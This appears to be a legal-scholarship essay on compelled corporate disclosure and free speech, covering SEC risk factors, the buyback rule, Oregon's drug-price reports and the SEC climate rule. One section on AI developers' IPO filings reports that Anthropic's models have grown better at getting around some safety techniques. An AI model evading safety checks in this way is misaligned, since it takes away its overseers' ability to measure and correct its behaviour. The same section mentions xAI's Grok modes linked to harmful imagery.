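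The SEC supplies no wording for risk factors, and Item 105 does not require a company to estimate how likely a risk is. The pump maker from the conflict-minerals example would have to disclose that it buys all its solder from one supplier if losing that supplier would seriously hurt its sales. It would not have to discuss the people who live near the supplier's mines unless trouble there could cost the company money.

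Companies must disclose the risk factors that are material. Until 2020 the rule covered the "most significant" factors. According to National Law Review, the SEC changed the wording to "material" because it wanted companies to concentrate on risks that reasonable investors would consider important. The definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which the Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned against a lower threshold because managers afraid of lawsuits might bury shareholders in trivia.

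For events that may never happen, the Court added a second step in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about secret merger talks. The investor weighs the probability of the event and its size relative to the company as a whole. A one-in-five chance that the pump maker will lose a customer is almost certainly material if that customer provides 40 percent of its revenue, and almost certainly immaterial if the customer provides 0.1 percent.

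Public companies must disclose some information whether or not it is material. *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, 2026) points out that the line items of Regulation S-K carry no general materiality qualifier, so a company must report its executives' pay even if investors would not consider it important. Item 105, which covers risk factors, requires companies to disclose only material risks.

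### Why companies want to write risk factors

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot recover damages over a forward-looking statement, such as a sales forecast, if the company identified it as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what might make it wrong. Even without a warning, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. This safe harbor grew out of an older judge-made doctrine under which a projection with a suitable warning "bespeaks caution". According to Lexis Practice Advisor's guidance for lawyers, well-drafted risk factors are important in defending against investors' claims.

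The safe harbor applies only to private suits, so the SEC can still bring a case. Congress also excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, so a company going public has to rely on the older doctrine. Neither the safe harbor nor the older doctrine protects a false statement about the present.

As a result, risk factors have spread well beyond the documents where the SEC requires them. *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (Eth and Greer, 2024) finds them in almost every public filing and press release. The risk in the title is that investors can sue over the warnings themselves.

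### When a company's judgment misleads

*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is the leading Supreme Court decision on misleading statements of opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing-home residents, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought its shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for material misstatements and omissions in the registration statement it files before selling securities.

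Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still create liability if the company does not hold it, or if the sentence contains a false fact, as when a firm says it believes its product is the best because of a patent it does not own. A company can also be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. If Omnicare had never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had told it the opposite of what it said it believed, the words "we believe" could mislead investors. Kagan added that a company does not have to disclose every fact that cuts against its view, and that investors should read an opinion together with its hedges and disclaimers.

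*Omnicare* is useful to anyone drafting a duty of risk self-assessment because it shows how a court can review a judgment without deciding whether it was right. Suppose a chemical company's filing calls a plant explosion a remote possibility, but its chief engineer has put the odds at one in ten. A court can ask whether management believed what it wrote, and how management handled the engineer's estimate, without knowing the true odds.

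Facebook warned in its early 2017 annual report that improper access to user data could harm its reputation and business. By then it had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained users' data. Facebook's share price fell in 2018 after newspapers revealed the scale of the affair, and shareholders sued. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let part of their case proceed. The majority reasoned that a company can mislead investors by describing an event as hypothetical when it has already happened, even if the company does not yet know whether the event will hurt its business.

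Facebook had argued that a risk factor concerns only future events. Judge Patrick Bumatay largely agreed in a partial dissent, because he read the warning as describing harm to the business, which had not yet occurred. The Supreme Court heard argument in November 2024 and dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands in the western states, where many technology companies have their headquarters. The ruling established only that the shareholders had alleged enough for their case to continue.

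A company can sometimes avoid this problem by keeping quiet. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main securities-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, does not let investors sue over pure silence, even if the SEC required the company to speak. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Section 11 covers the omission of required facts, so silence is riskier in a registration statement than in an annual report.

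### The SEC's plans to narrow the duty

Companies usually respond to these risks by warning about everything, as Marshall feared in 1976. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wants to reverse this. In a speech on February 17, 2026, reported in Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), he said companies could focus on distinctive risks if they did not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency" to guard against lawsuits. He had asked early that year, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, for public comments on how to stop Regulation S-K from requiring immaterial disclosure. Jones Day's *SEC outlines 2026 disclosure reform priorities* (2026) summarizes his aim as the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, based on financial materiality.

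The SEC's formal proposals have addressed risk factors only indirectly. On May 19, 2026, it proposed extending the lighter disclosure rules for smaller companies to most public companies. RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026) puts the share at about 81 percent and also describes a five-year "on-ramp" for newly listed companies. Smaller companies can already omit risk factors from their annual reports, so many more companies might do so if the SEC extends that exemption too. On November 13, the agency proposed changes to another part of Regulation S-K, which concern executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

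Atkins's reforms would bring the duty closer to what investors need. This would make the duty easier to defend as investor protection, but a poorer model for laws that serve people other than investors.

### Why nobody has struck it down

Item 105 has survived partly because companies have had little reason to challenge it. Risk factors help them defend against shareholder suits, and a company that stopped writing them would give up that defense. Courts have therefore had few occasions to test Item 105 against the First Amendment, so its survival is weaker evidence than decisions upholding it would be.

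The broadest legal explanation is that First Amendment law treats securities regulation as a separate category. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the kinds of communication that governments regulate without violating the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit developed the idea in *SEC v. Wall Street Publishing Institute* (1988). The defendant published *Stock Market Magazine*, which ran flattering articles about companies. The SEC claimed that some of those companies had given the magazine something of value in return, and that a 1933 law required the publisher to tell readers.

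Judge Laurence Silberman's opinion held that the First Amendment allowed this kind of disclosure requirement. He treated speech about buying and selling securities as a distinct category, over which the government has at least as much power as it has over commercial speech. Without that power, he reasoned, the government could not regulate the securities market. However, he did not set out a test, and the case concerned a publisher that allegedly hid that it was paid to praise a stock. Requiring it to disclose the payment corrected a misleading impression, which *Zauderer* would permit even on its narrowest reading.

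Defenders of the conflict-minerals rule cited *Wall Street Publishing* to the D.C. Circuit, but in 2014 Judge Randolph rejected their broad reading of it. He took the case to be about misleading speech used to sell securities. If the "securities" label were enough to justify a disclosure requirement, he wrote, Congress could require companies to disclose in their annual reports the labor conditions in their foreign factories or the political ideologies of their board members. He considered both requirements obviously repugnant to the First Amendment.

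The first of his two examples is stronger. A director's political beliefs are private and have little to do with running most companies. Working conditions in a factory, however, can lead to strikes, lawsuits and lost customers, so a company may already have to discuss them as a risk factor. Randolph argued that the label does not decide the question, and the second example supports him only if the disclosure has no connection to investors.

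After the rehearing, Randolph and Srinivasan (2015), in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, disagreed about what the many existing disclosures prove. Srinivasan's dissent started from the fact that issuers of securities already make many kinds of disclosures about their products. Randolph answered with a line from Dickens mocking the idea that "whatever is is right". He also argued that the conflict-minerals rule differed from the others because it was not meant to protect investors. He quoted Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, who shared the law's humanitarian aims but questioned using securities disclosure to pursue them. Randolph did not cast doubt on ordinary investor disclosure, and he left room to uphold it by distinguishing it from the rule he was striking down.

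The connection to a sale explains this difference better than the securities label does. A company selling shares knows far more about its business than buyers do, and if it stays silent about a serious danger, they may assume there is none. The Court used similar reasoning in *Zauderer* about an advertisement that left out court costs. A prospectus also proposes a commercial transaction, so it meets the narrower definition of commercial speech from *Central Hudson*.

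The argument is weaker for annual reports. When one investor buys a pump maker's shares from another, the company sells nothing and receives nothing. But it chose to list its shares publicly, and it benefits when investors trust the market, because it may want to sell more shares or pay its staff with them. Its connection to these investors is looser than its connection to the readers of a prospectus, but far closer than a phone maker's connection to a war.

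The company's freedom to choose its words also helps the duty survive, because it avoids the objection that defeated the conflict-minerals label. But this cannot be the main reason, since executive-pay tables have also survived and leave companies almost no choice of form.

Federal securities disclosure dates back to 1933, so it might qualify as the long tradition that *Chiles* requires. But a tradition of disclosing financial risks to investors would not automatically cover a duty to disclose safety risks to the public.

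### Scholars on the exception

Nicholas Wolfson, in *The First Amendment and the SEC* (1988), argued that there should be no securities exception because he found no principled reason to protect speech about companies and their shares less than speech about politics. Frederick Schauer, in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004), observed that lawyers hardly ever treat securities regulation as a First Amendment matter. He thought history, politics and culture explained this better than any theory of free speech. His account describes the exception well but offers little help when someone challenges it, because a boundary based on habit can shift as habits change.

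In *Corporate Speech, Securities Regulation, and an Institutional Approach to the First Amendment* (2006), Michael Siebecker warned that companies increasingly mix political and commercial messages, so stronger First Amendment protection for the political ones could undermine securities law. He proposed that courts treat securities regulation as an institution with its own needs and, for that reason, give it more latitude under the First Amendment.

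The dispute took on practical importance when investors and regulators began to ask for environmental and social information. In *What's "Controversial" About ESG?* (2023), Sean Griffith argued that lenient review of securities disclosure depends on investor protection. In his view, a rule that serves a political or social cause loses that justification and becomes controversial in the sense that *Zauderer* excludes. Defenders of these rules reply that many investors want the information, and Madison Condon gave one reason in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A large fund owns shares in most of the market, so if one company's pollution damages other companies, the fund loses money on its shares in them.

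If courts accepted Condon's reasoning as a definition of materiality, very little would fall outside it, since most large harms eventually affect some company in a broad portfolio. The reasoning explains well why funds care about such harms, but it is a poor way to define a limited exception. In *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), Ann Lipton argued for a separate disclosure system for workers, consumers and the public, rather than a broader view of what matters to investors. That approach would be more candid, but it would give up the best constitutional argument for Item 105. The SEC's climate rule tried to keep that argument by relying on materiality.

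### AI risk in two prospectuses

Two AI developers wrote risk factors for IPOs in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

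Anthropic's warnings are extreme for a prospectus. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline. Only the warning about getting around safety techniques describes something that has already happened, which is the kind of fact the Facebook ruling gives companies reason to state plainly.

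SpaceX took more precautions against that ruling. Its *S-1/A* opens the risk section by describing the disclosures as the company's "beliefs and opinions" and adds that references to past events are only examples. Under *Omnicare*, a court would read the warnings in light of this disclaimer, but it might still find that a particular warning that something "could" happen misled investors. The disclaimer also complicates the free-speech debate, because if risk factors are opinions, they are hardly "purely factual", and *Zauderer* alone cannot explain why the government may require them.

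The same filing describes harms from the investor's point of view. SpaceX discloses that its chatbot, Grok, has "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes that present heightened risks, including nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. It reports investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people used its AI products to make sexualized images of children. It then warns that the company could face fines, lose markets and receive bad publicity. Item 105 does not require SpaceX to report how often Grok produces such images, how it tested the modes before release or how many people the images have hurt. The same section lists California's and New York's laws on advanced AI as risks to the business because they could raise costs or force SpaceX to restrict features.

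Critics of the SpaceX and Anthropic filings have asked for different things. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group, which complained that SpaceX had not mentioned Elon Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" and wanted to know whether xAI was still worth its recorded value. That dispute is about materiality, and securities law has the tools to resolve it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote so much about risks to investors and so little about risks to everyone else. Stricter enforcement of Item 105 would not address that objection.

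Shareholders' expected loss from an AI disaster can be far smaller than the world's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI developer is worth $500 billion and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its model causes a disaster costing the world $50 trillion. The shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $500 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the company's value. The world's expected loss is $50 billion a year, a hundred times as much. Courts do not apply materiality as a formula, and a careful lawyer would mention the disaster anyway. But once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it ten times larger does not increase the shareholders' loss. In its filing, as quoted by Nolan, Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. People who own no shares would bear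 most of the uninsured loss.

An investor would certainly care about the risk of human extinction from AI, but selling her shares would not make her safer, so the information hardly helps her choose between stocks. She might use it as a voter. This may be one reason a company can satisfy Item 105 with a short, general warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, but Item 105 does not require companies to attach a probability to any risk.

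Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct against shareholders' profits. That duty governs how the directors run the company and does not widen Item 105, so even a developer with this duty writes its risk factors for people who might buy its stock. Chakravorti wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Its readers would not be buying anything, so a government that required it could not rely on the link to a sale.

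## Explaining business decisions: share buybacks and Oregon drug prices

Risk factors describe what might go wrong, but two recent cases involved rules that required companies to explain what they had already done. One rule covered share buybacks and the other covered drug price increases. Business groups argued in both cases that requiring companies to give reasons is unconstitutional compelled speech, and federal appeals courts rejected that argument. The SEC's buyback rule was still struck down for reasons unrelated to speech, and the drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to hear their case.

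### What the buyback rule required

A company may buy back its own shares because its managers think the market undervalues them, which is good news for anyone who keeps their shares. But the managers may also want to hit a target for earnings per share. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and has 100 million shares, so it earns $1 per share, and its chief executive gets a bonus if that figure reaches $1.05. If the company buys back 5 million shares, earnings per share rise to just over $1.05 and she gets her bonus, even though the company's total earnings have not increased.

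The SEC studied share buybacks and concluded that they can be an efficient use of capital, but it thought investors needed help telling good buybacks from bad ones. The rule it adopted in May 2023 required companies to report each day's purchases in a quarterly filing and to explain, without boilerplate, why they had bought the shares. The SEC suggested topics to cover, such as other possible uses of the money and whether the company thought its shares were undervalued, but covering them did not guarantee that an explanation was adequate.

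Nine days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

### Why the speech claim failed

In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC*, Judge Jerry Smith (2023) addressed the constitutional question first and applied *Zauderer* review, the lenient test for factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. Because the parties did not dispute that the rule concerned commercial speech, Smith did not have to consider Judge Randolph's view, from the conflict-minerals case, that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale.

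The Chamber argued that a company's view of why a buyback makes business sense is subjective and cannot be "purely factual". Smith replied that Fifth Circuit precedent had settled the question. In *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022), the court upheld a Texas law that required large social media platforms to tell users why they removed a post. It treated those explanations as factual and uncontroversial, so Smith concluded that a company's reasons for buying shares must be factual too.

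The Chamber called buybacks one of the most controversial decisions a company can make, and Smith answered this claim in the same way. He found it hard to think of a more controversial topic than social media censorship. If a platform's reasons for removing posts were uncontroversial, he reasoned, so were a company's reasons for a buyback. He read *NIFLA* narrowly, as holding only that abortion is too controversial for *Zauderer* to apply.

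The rule also had to be justified and not unduly burdensome. Smith thought the SEC had identified a real gap between what companies and investors know, and added that the court did not have to find the agency's reasoning persuasive. The burden was light because each company would write its own explanation, in an SEC filing, and could say whatever it liked elsewhere. He contrasted this with the notice in *NIFLA*, a 29-word government statement that clinics might have to include in up to 13 languages.

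Smith's argument relies heavily on *NetChoice v. Paxton*. He never independently explained why a company's reason for a decision counts as a fact, and in 2024 the Supreme Court set aside the *Paxton* judgment on other grounds. His ruling still stands, but that precedent is weaker than it was when he wrote.

### Why the rule fell anyway

The Chamber won under the Administrative Procedure Act. The SEC had said that it could not quantify many of the rule's effects, and it had invited the public to send data that would help. Smith agreed that the law did not generally require the agency to quantify a rule's effects, but the Chamber had responded by suggesting three ways to do so. The SEC could use academic databases to find out how often executives' bonuses depend on earnings per share, repeat a British study that estimated how many companies had used buybacks to trigger bonuses, and examine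 how investors behave in countries that require more frequent reports. The SEC admitted that it had considered none of these suggestions. It first tried to answer them at oral argument, which was too late.

The SEC also gave a weak account of the rule's benefits. It never showed that improperly motivated buybacks were a real problem. It argued that investors could be uncertain about motives as long as such buybacks were possible. Smith responded that the value of reducing uncertainty depends on how likely and how serious the feared event is. The agency also claimed that the rule would make share prices more accurate by releasing valuable information that companies were keeping from competitors, but when it estimated costs, it assumed that the disclosures would reveal little of value.

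Smith gave the SEC 30 days to repair the rule, but the agency did not. *Share Repurchase Rule vacated* (Tonkovic, 2023) reports that the panel struck the rule down on December 19, 2023, finding it "no less flawed—and no less unlawful" than before.

This was the reverse of the conflict-minerals case, in which the SEC won on administrative law and lost on speech. Congress had ordered the SEC to write the conflict-minerals rule, but the agency wrote the buyback rule on its own initiative. Randolph wanted evidence that a phrase in a report would reduce suffering in the Congo, while Smith asked only whether explanations would inform investors. Under Smith's reasoning, the buyback duty would have survived if Congress had written it into a statute.

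### Oregon's price reports

In 2018, Oregon's legislature required drug manufacturers to explain certain price increases. The law applies to a drug that costs at least $100 a month if the manufacturer raised its list price by 10 percent or more in the previous calendar year. A company that raised a price from $200 to $230 a month, for example, would have to report to a state agency. Two Ninth Circuit judges, Koh and Bea (2025), disagreed at length about the law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

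Most of the report is figures, including the drug's price history, its sales revenue and profit, the cost of making and marketing it, and the ten highest prices paid for it abroad. The company must also report the "factors that contributed to the price increase". A state regulation expanded this requirement into a narrative explaining all the major financial and nonfinancial factors behind the decision to raise the price and the size of the increase.

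The agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023 manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association. As of the 2025 decision, Oregon had not published any of them.

PhRMA sued in 2019, and Judge Michael Mosman of the federal district court in Oregon ruled for it in 2024. He accepted that the reports were commercial speech, and he did not think the explanations were the kind of non-factual statement that rules out *Zauderer*. But he applied intermediate scrutiny because high drug prices are a controversial subject and the law made companies justify their side. The law failed because Oregon had no data showing that it would lower drug prices and had not shown that it was narrow enough. Mosman struck down the whole list of required information, although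 the parties had argued only about the duty to give reasons.

### Koh's answer

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed, 2–1. Judge Lucy Koh, joined by Judge Jennifer Sung, first considered which test should govern reports that companies file with the government. PhRMA wanted strict scrutiny for all of them unless they are commercial speech. Koh pointed out that this would endanger many ordinary filings, such as the tax form on which charities describe their work. She preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for reports that force the filer to make a political or ideological statement. But earlier Ninth Circuit decisions might have required PhRMA's approach, so she applied it and still ruled for Oregon.

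She considered the reports commercial speech because they describe products on sale and help buyers negotiate. She did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the law also passed intermediate scrutiny.

Koh disagreed with Mosman mainly about the law's purpose. He had asked whether it would lower prices, and she answered that Oregon had never promised this. The legislature wanted buyers to know more when they bargain. Oregon is itself a large buyer, and spent more than $1.3 billion on drugs for patients in two public health programs in 2022. Publishing information about prices and costs obviously serves the legislature's goal, so Koh relied on common sense instead of data. Srinivasan had defended the conflict-minerals label similarly, by pointing to the law's immediate aim. A disclosure law is therefore much easier to defend when the state gives it a modest goal than when the state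 promises to solve the underlying problem.

Some evidence suggested that Oregon's law might do more. Supporters cited figures from Vermont, where the number of drugs with price increases large enough to trigger a report fell by 79 percent in the four years after a similar law passed. This is a correlation, and companies may have kept their increases just below the threshold.

PhRMA barely contested whether the law was narrow enough, objecting only that Oregon had left out other businesses in the supply chain. Koh replied that a state may address a problem one part at a time. She also considered it less intrusive for the state to publish the reports than to make companies put the same information in their advertisements. The Supreme Court had recommended publication by the state in *Riley* (1988), a case about what professional fundraisers must tell donors.

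### Two California laws in the way

Koh had to distinguish two 2024 decisions in which the Ninth Circuit had applied strict scrutiny to laws requiring company reports. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made online businesses identify the risks their services posed to children and plan how to reduce them. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned another California law, which made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated that content.

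Koh read both decisions as concerning subjective opinions on politically fraught subjects. A drug maker, by contrast, could report the factors it had considered "as a matter of historical fact". Oregon's lawyer had told the court that a short list would be enough, such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". Koh also noted that SEC rules already require companies to explain what their executive-pay programs are designed to reward.

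Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He did not object to most of the figures, such as sales revenue and past prices, but he thought a company's reasons for a price were not commercial speech. Someone buying a Ford pickup does not expect the dealer to explain how Ford's managers expect competitors to price their trucks. He concluded that strict scrutiny should apply, and Oregon had not claimed that its law could survive it.

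Bea also doubted that a short list would always be enough. Suppose a company raises a price because it expects tariffs to hurt rivals that make their drugs abroad. It would have to disclose that forecast as a major factor in the increase. Another company might have limited its increase because it feared a public outcry, and its explanation could reveal what its managers think about politicians and the free market. He added that drug prices are a political subject, citing a 2024 Gallup survey in which 47 percent of respondents ranked reducing drug costs among the most important issues for their vote.

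His best argument was that the California law in *X Corp.* had also asked about existing facts, yet the court had still found that the platforms were implicitly giving opinions. That law asked what policies each platform already had, and a platform without a policy on hate speech could answer "not applicable". If he is right, the phrase "historical fact" cannot distinguish the two cases. Koh also distinguished them on the ground that people argue about the meaning of hate speech whether or not anyone is selling anything, whereas a drug's distribution costs mean little apart from the drug. This works well for costs but less well for reasons, which were what PhRMA had challenged.

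Less is now at stake in practice because Oregon amended its regulation during the appeal to make the detailed narrative voluntary. The statute still requires companies to report the factors.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in February 2026. The Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026), petition 25-1018, shows that Oregon initially declined to respond and that the Court then requested a response. The AI company xAI filed a brief in March. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* lists two questions. The first is whether a reporting duty receives and survives intermediate scrutiny as long as it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. The second concerns PhRMA's separate claim that publishing trade secrets would take its members' property without compensation, which all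 three Ninth Circuit judges had rejected.

On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, whether it should hear the case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, quotes an estimate that the Court eventually takes 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it makes this request. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which wants the Court to reverse. Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* lists the petition as pending, so Koh's decision remains binding in the Ninth Circuit.

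Morgan also describes xAI's argument, in its brief, that if Oregon wins, a government could demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting. That argument overstates Koh's ruling. She wrote that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a sufficient interest, and she relied on Oregon's wish to make bargaining fairer. Still, most companies know more about their products than their customers do, so a state could describe many disclosure laws as correcting that imbalance.

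Her preferred approach to government reports is more vulnerable to challenge than her holding, because *Chiles*, which the Supreme Court decided after *Stolfi*, makes it harder to establish new categories of less protected speech. Oregon could respond that tax returns and accident reports have a long history, but few of them require anyone to explain a business strategy.

### Why explanations fared better than the label

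The SEC wrote the phrase that the D.C. Circuit struck down, and a pump maker that could not trace its tin would have had to publish that phrase under its own name. Under the buyback rule, each company would have written its own explanation, which was one reason Smith found the burden light. Oregon also lets companies write their own answers, but the state chooses the topics. Bea thought that a list made up largely of costs implies that only rising costs can justify a higher price. Koh compared the list to a nutrition label, whose readers understand that the government picked the categories. Her comparison is fair up to a point, but manufacturers do not have to explain decisions such as adding sugar on a nutrition label.

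The explanations also concerned the companies' own decisions. A board that approved a buyback has minutes, emails and memories of why it did so. The conflict-minerals label, by contrast, concerned what a purchase might have financed several steps away in the supply chain, which the pump maker could not find out.

The cases differ less clearly in whether the disclosure assigns blame to the company. Randolph objected that the label made a company confess to some responsibility for a war. A buyback explanation can be flattering, since a company may truthfully say that its shares were cheap. Oregon's duty is less neutral, because it applies only to manufacturers and only after a large price increase. PhRMA took these limits as a message that manufacturers are responsible for high prices. Koh replied that manufacturers may use the report to reject that message and blame taxes, regulations or manufacturing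 costs. Bea thought this made matters worse, because it drew manufacturers into a public argument about who is at fault. A manufacturer could not stay out of that argument by remaining silent, but it could answer briefly without admitting wrongdoing.

### Whether a motive is a fact

Bea also argued that stating a motive is itself a judgment. Oregon's regulation required a "narrative" and an "explanation", and he quoted dictionary definitions under which a narrative involves selecting events and an explanation involves interpreting them. His argument has some force for corporate boards, because nine directors may approve the same buyback for nine different reasons, and whoever drafts the filing must decide which reasons to present as the company's.

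Securities law nevertheless treats stated reasons as facts for some purposes. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the Supreme Court held that directors can mislead shareholders by misstating why they recommend a merger, because in giving a reason they also claim to have acted on it. If a chief executive emails a colleague that the company must buy 5 million shares before December to save her bonus, and the filing mentions only undervalued shares, a court can find the explanation misleading without deciding whether the buyback was wise.

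That makes a motive factual enough to support a fraud claim. But the case concerned directors who had given a misleading reason, not directors who wanted to give none, so it does not make every compelled account of a motive "purely factual" under *Zauderer*. The better view is that this depends on how much explanation the law requires. Citing "research costs" is close to stating a plain fact, but explaining why the company raised the price by 15 percent instead of 12 involves forecasts, compromises and guesses about rivals. Buyers would also learn very little from the short list that made Oregon's law easier to defend, whereas the SEC had forbidden boilerplate because it wanted investors to learn more.

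Even read generously, *Stolfi* gives limited support to laws about future harm. Company records can show why a drug maker raised a price last year, but they cannot establish how likely an online service is to harm a child. *NetChoice v. Bonta* involved that kind of question, and Koh distinguished the decision and left it intact.

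## The SEC climate disclosure rule: Iowa v. SEC

The SEC's climate rule of March 2024 required public companies to report facts from their own records and to predict how climate change might harm their businesses. States, companies and trade groups challenged it in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing among other things that it compelled speech. The court has not decided whether they were right, because the SEC stopped defending the rule in 2025 and the judges would not rule on it while the agency had not settled its own position.

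### What the rule asked for

The SEC adopted the rule on March 6, 2024. Three Democratic commissioners voted for it and two Republicans against, according to the Associated Press (2026). The SEC (2024) defended the rule in a brief that August, quoting throughout from the release that adopted it. The rule covered physical risks, such as floods, and transition risks, which arise when laws or markets shift toward lower-carbon products.

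Suppose the garden-pump maker has one factory, beside a river that sometimes floods, and buys electricity from a utility that burns coal. The rule would have required it to identify any climate-related risk that had materially affected, or was reasonably likely to materially affect, its strategy, results or finances, and to discuss the effects. A flood that stopped production could qualify, as could a carbon tax that raised its electricity bill.

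Several other duties applied only to companies that already had climate oversight, targets or planning tools. If the pump maker's board oversaw climate risks, the company had to describe that oversight. If it had promised to halve its emissions by 2035, and the promise materially affected its business, it had to disclose the promise and its progress. The same applied to planning tools such as an internal carbon price, which a company charges itself on paper when it compares projects. The rule did not require any company to adopt a target or a carbon price.

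Larger companies also had to report their Scope 1 emissions, which come from sources they own or control, and their Scope 2 emissions, which come mainly from generating the electricity they buy. The duty applied only if the figures were material, and large emissions alone did not trigger it. Three years after its first report, a company would also need an attestation, in which an outside reviewer vouches for the figures. Finally, companies had to show the costs of floods, storms and other severe weather in their financial statements if the totals passed certain thresholds.

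The SEC's 2022 proposal went further. It would have required some companies to report Scope 3 emissions, which come from their suppliers and from the use of their products, if those emissions were material or if the company had set an emissions target that included them. The pump maker might have had to estimate emissions from the smelter that supplies its tin and from customers running its pumps.

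The SEC received more than 24,000 comments on its proposed rule. Benjamin (2026), in *The SEC and Climate Litigation*, examined 102 of them and found a number of investors and companies broadly in favor, with reservations about Scope 3. Insurers, who pay for much of the damage from storms, were less supportive than she had expected. Allstate wanted Scope 3 reporting to be voluntary, and the American Council of Life Insurers opposed the whole rule. In the final rule, the SEC dropped Scope 3, which commenters had called the most expensive part and the hardest to determine. It also limited most of the duties to material information and shortened the requirements for financial statements. Dropping Scope 3 largely avoided the tracing problem that made the conflict-minerals reports uninformative.

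### Facts and forecasts

Most of what remained was factual. The pump maker's accounts would show what it spent on repairs after a flood, its board minutes would show whether the directors had discussed the river, and any target would be a decision the company had already made.

Emissions figures are harder to classify. The SEC considered the methods for calculating Scope 1 and 2 emissions well established, but the figures depend on estimates, and companies had to describe their methods and main assumptions. Identifying risks that were "reasonably likely" to have a material impact plainly required judgment, since two honest managers at the same factory could disagree about the likelihood of a flood, and even more about that of a carbon tax.

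The limits that made the rule less expensive to comply with also required companies to make more judgments. If the rule had required every company to report its emissions, the pump maker would only have had to calculate them. Under the final rule, it first had to decide whether the figures were material, and the answer could depend on whether it expected new regulation. A legislature that limits a disclosure duty to material information therefore reduces the burden but makes the duty less purely factual.

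The SEC made a similar distinction when it protected companies from private lawsuits over their targets, carbon prices and transition plans, but not over statements of historical fact.

### The First Amendment dispute

The SEC argued that the lenient *Zauderer* test governed the whole rule. It said securities filings are commercial speech because they help investors decide whether to buy, hold or sell. It relied on the broader *Central Hudson* definition, which covers speech solely about economic interests.

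The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petitioners’ Joint Reply Brief* (2024) answered that commercial speech has to propose a transaction, and these disclosures do not. It added that the rule failed even the broader definition, because environmental groups such as the Sierra Club had supported it for its environmental benefits. This second argument is weak, because a sentence about what a flood would cost the pump maker concerns money, no matter who wants to read it. The Sierra Club had sued the SEC over gaps in the rule. When it dropped that suit in 2024, it said the rule would give it better information about companies' financial risks, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Iowa v. Securities & Exchange Commission*.

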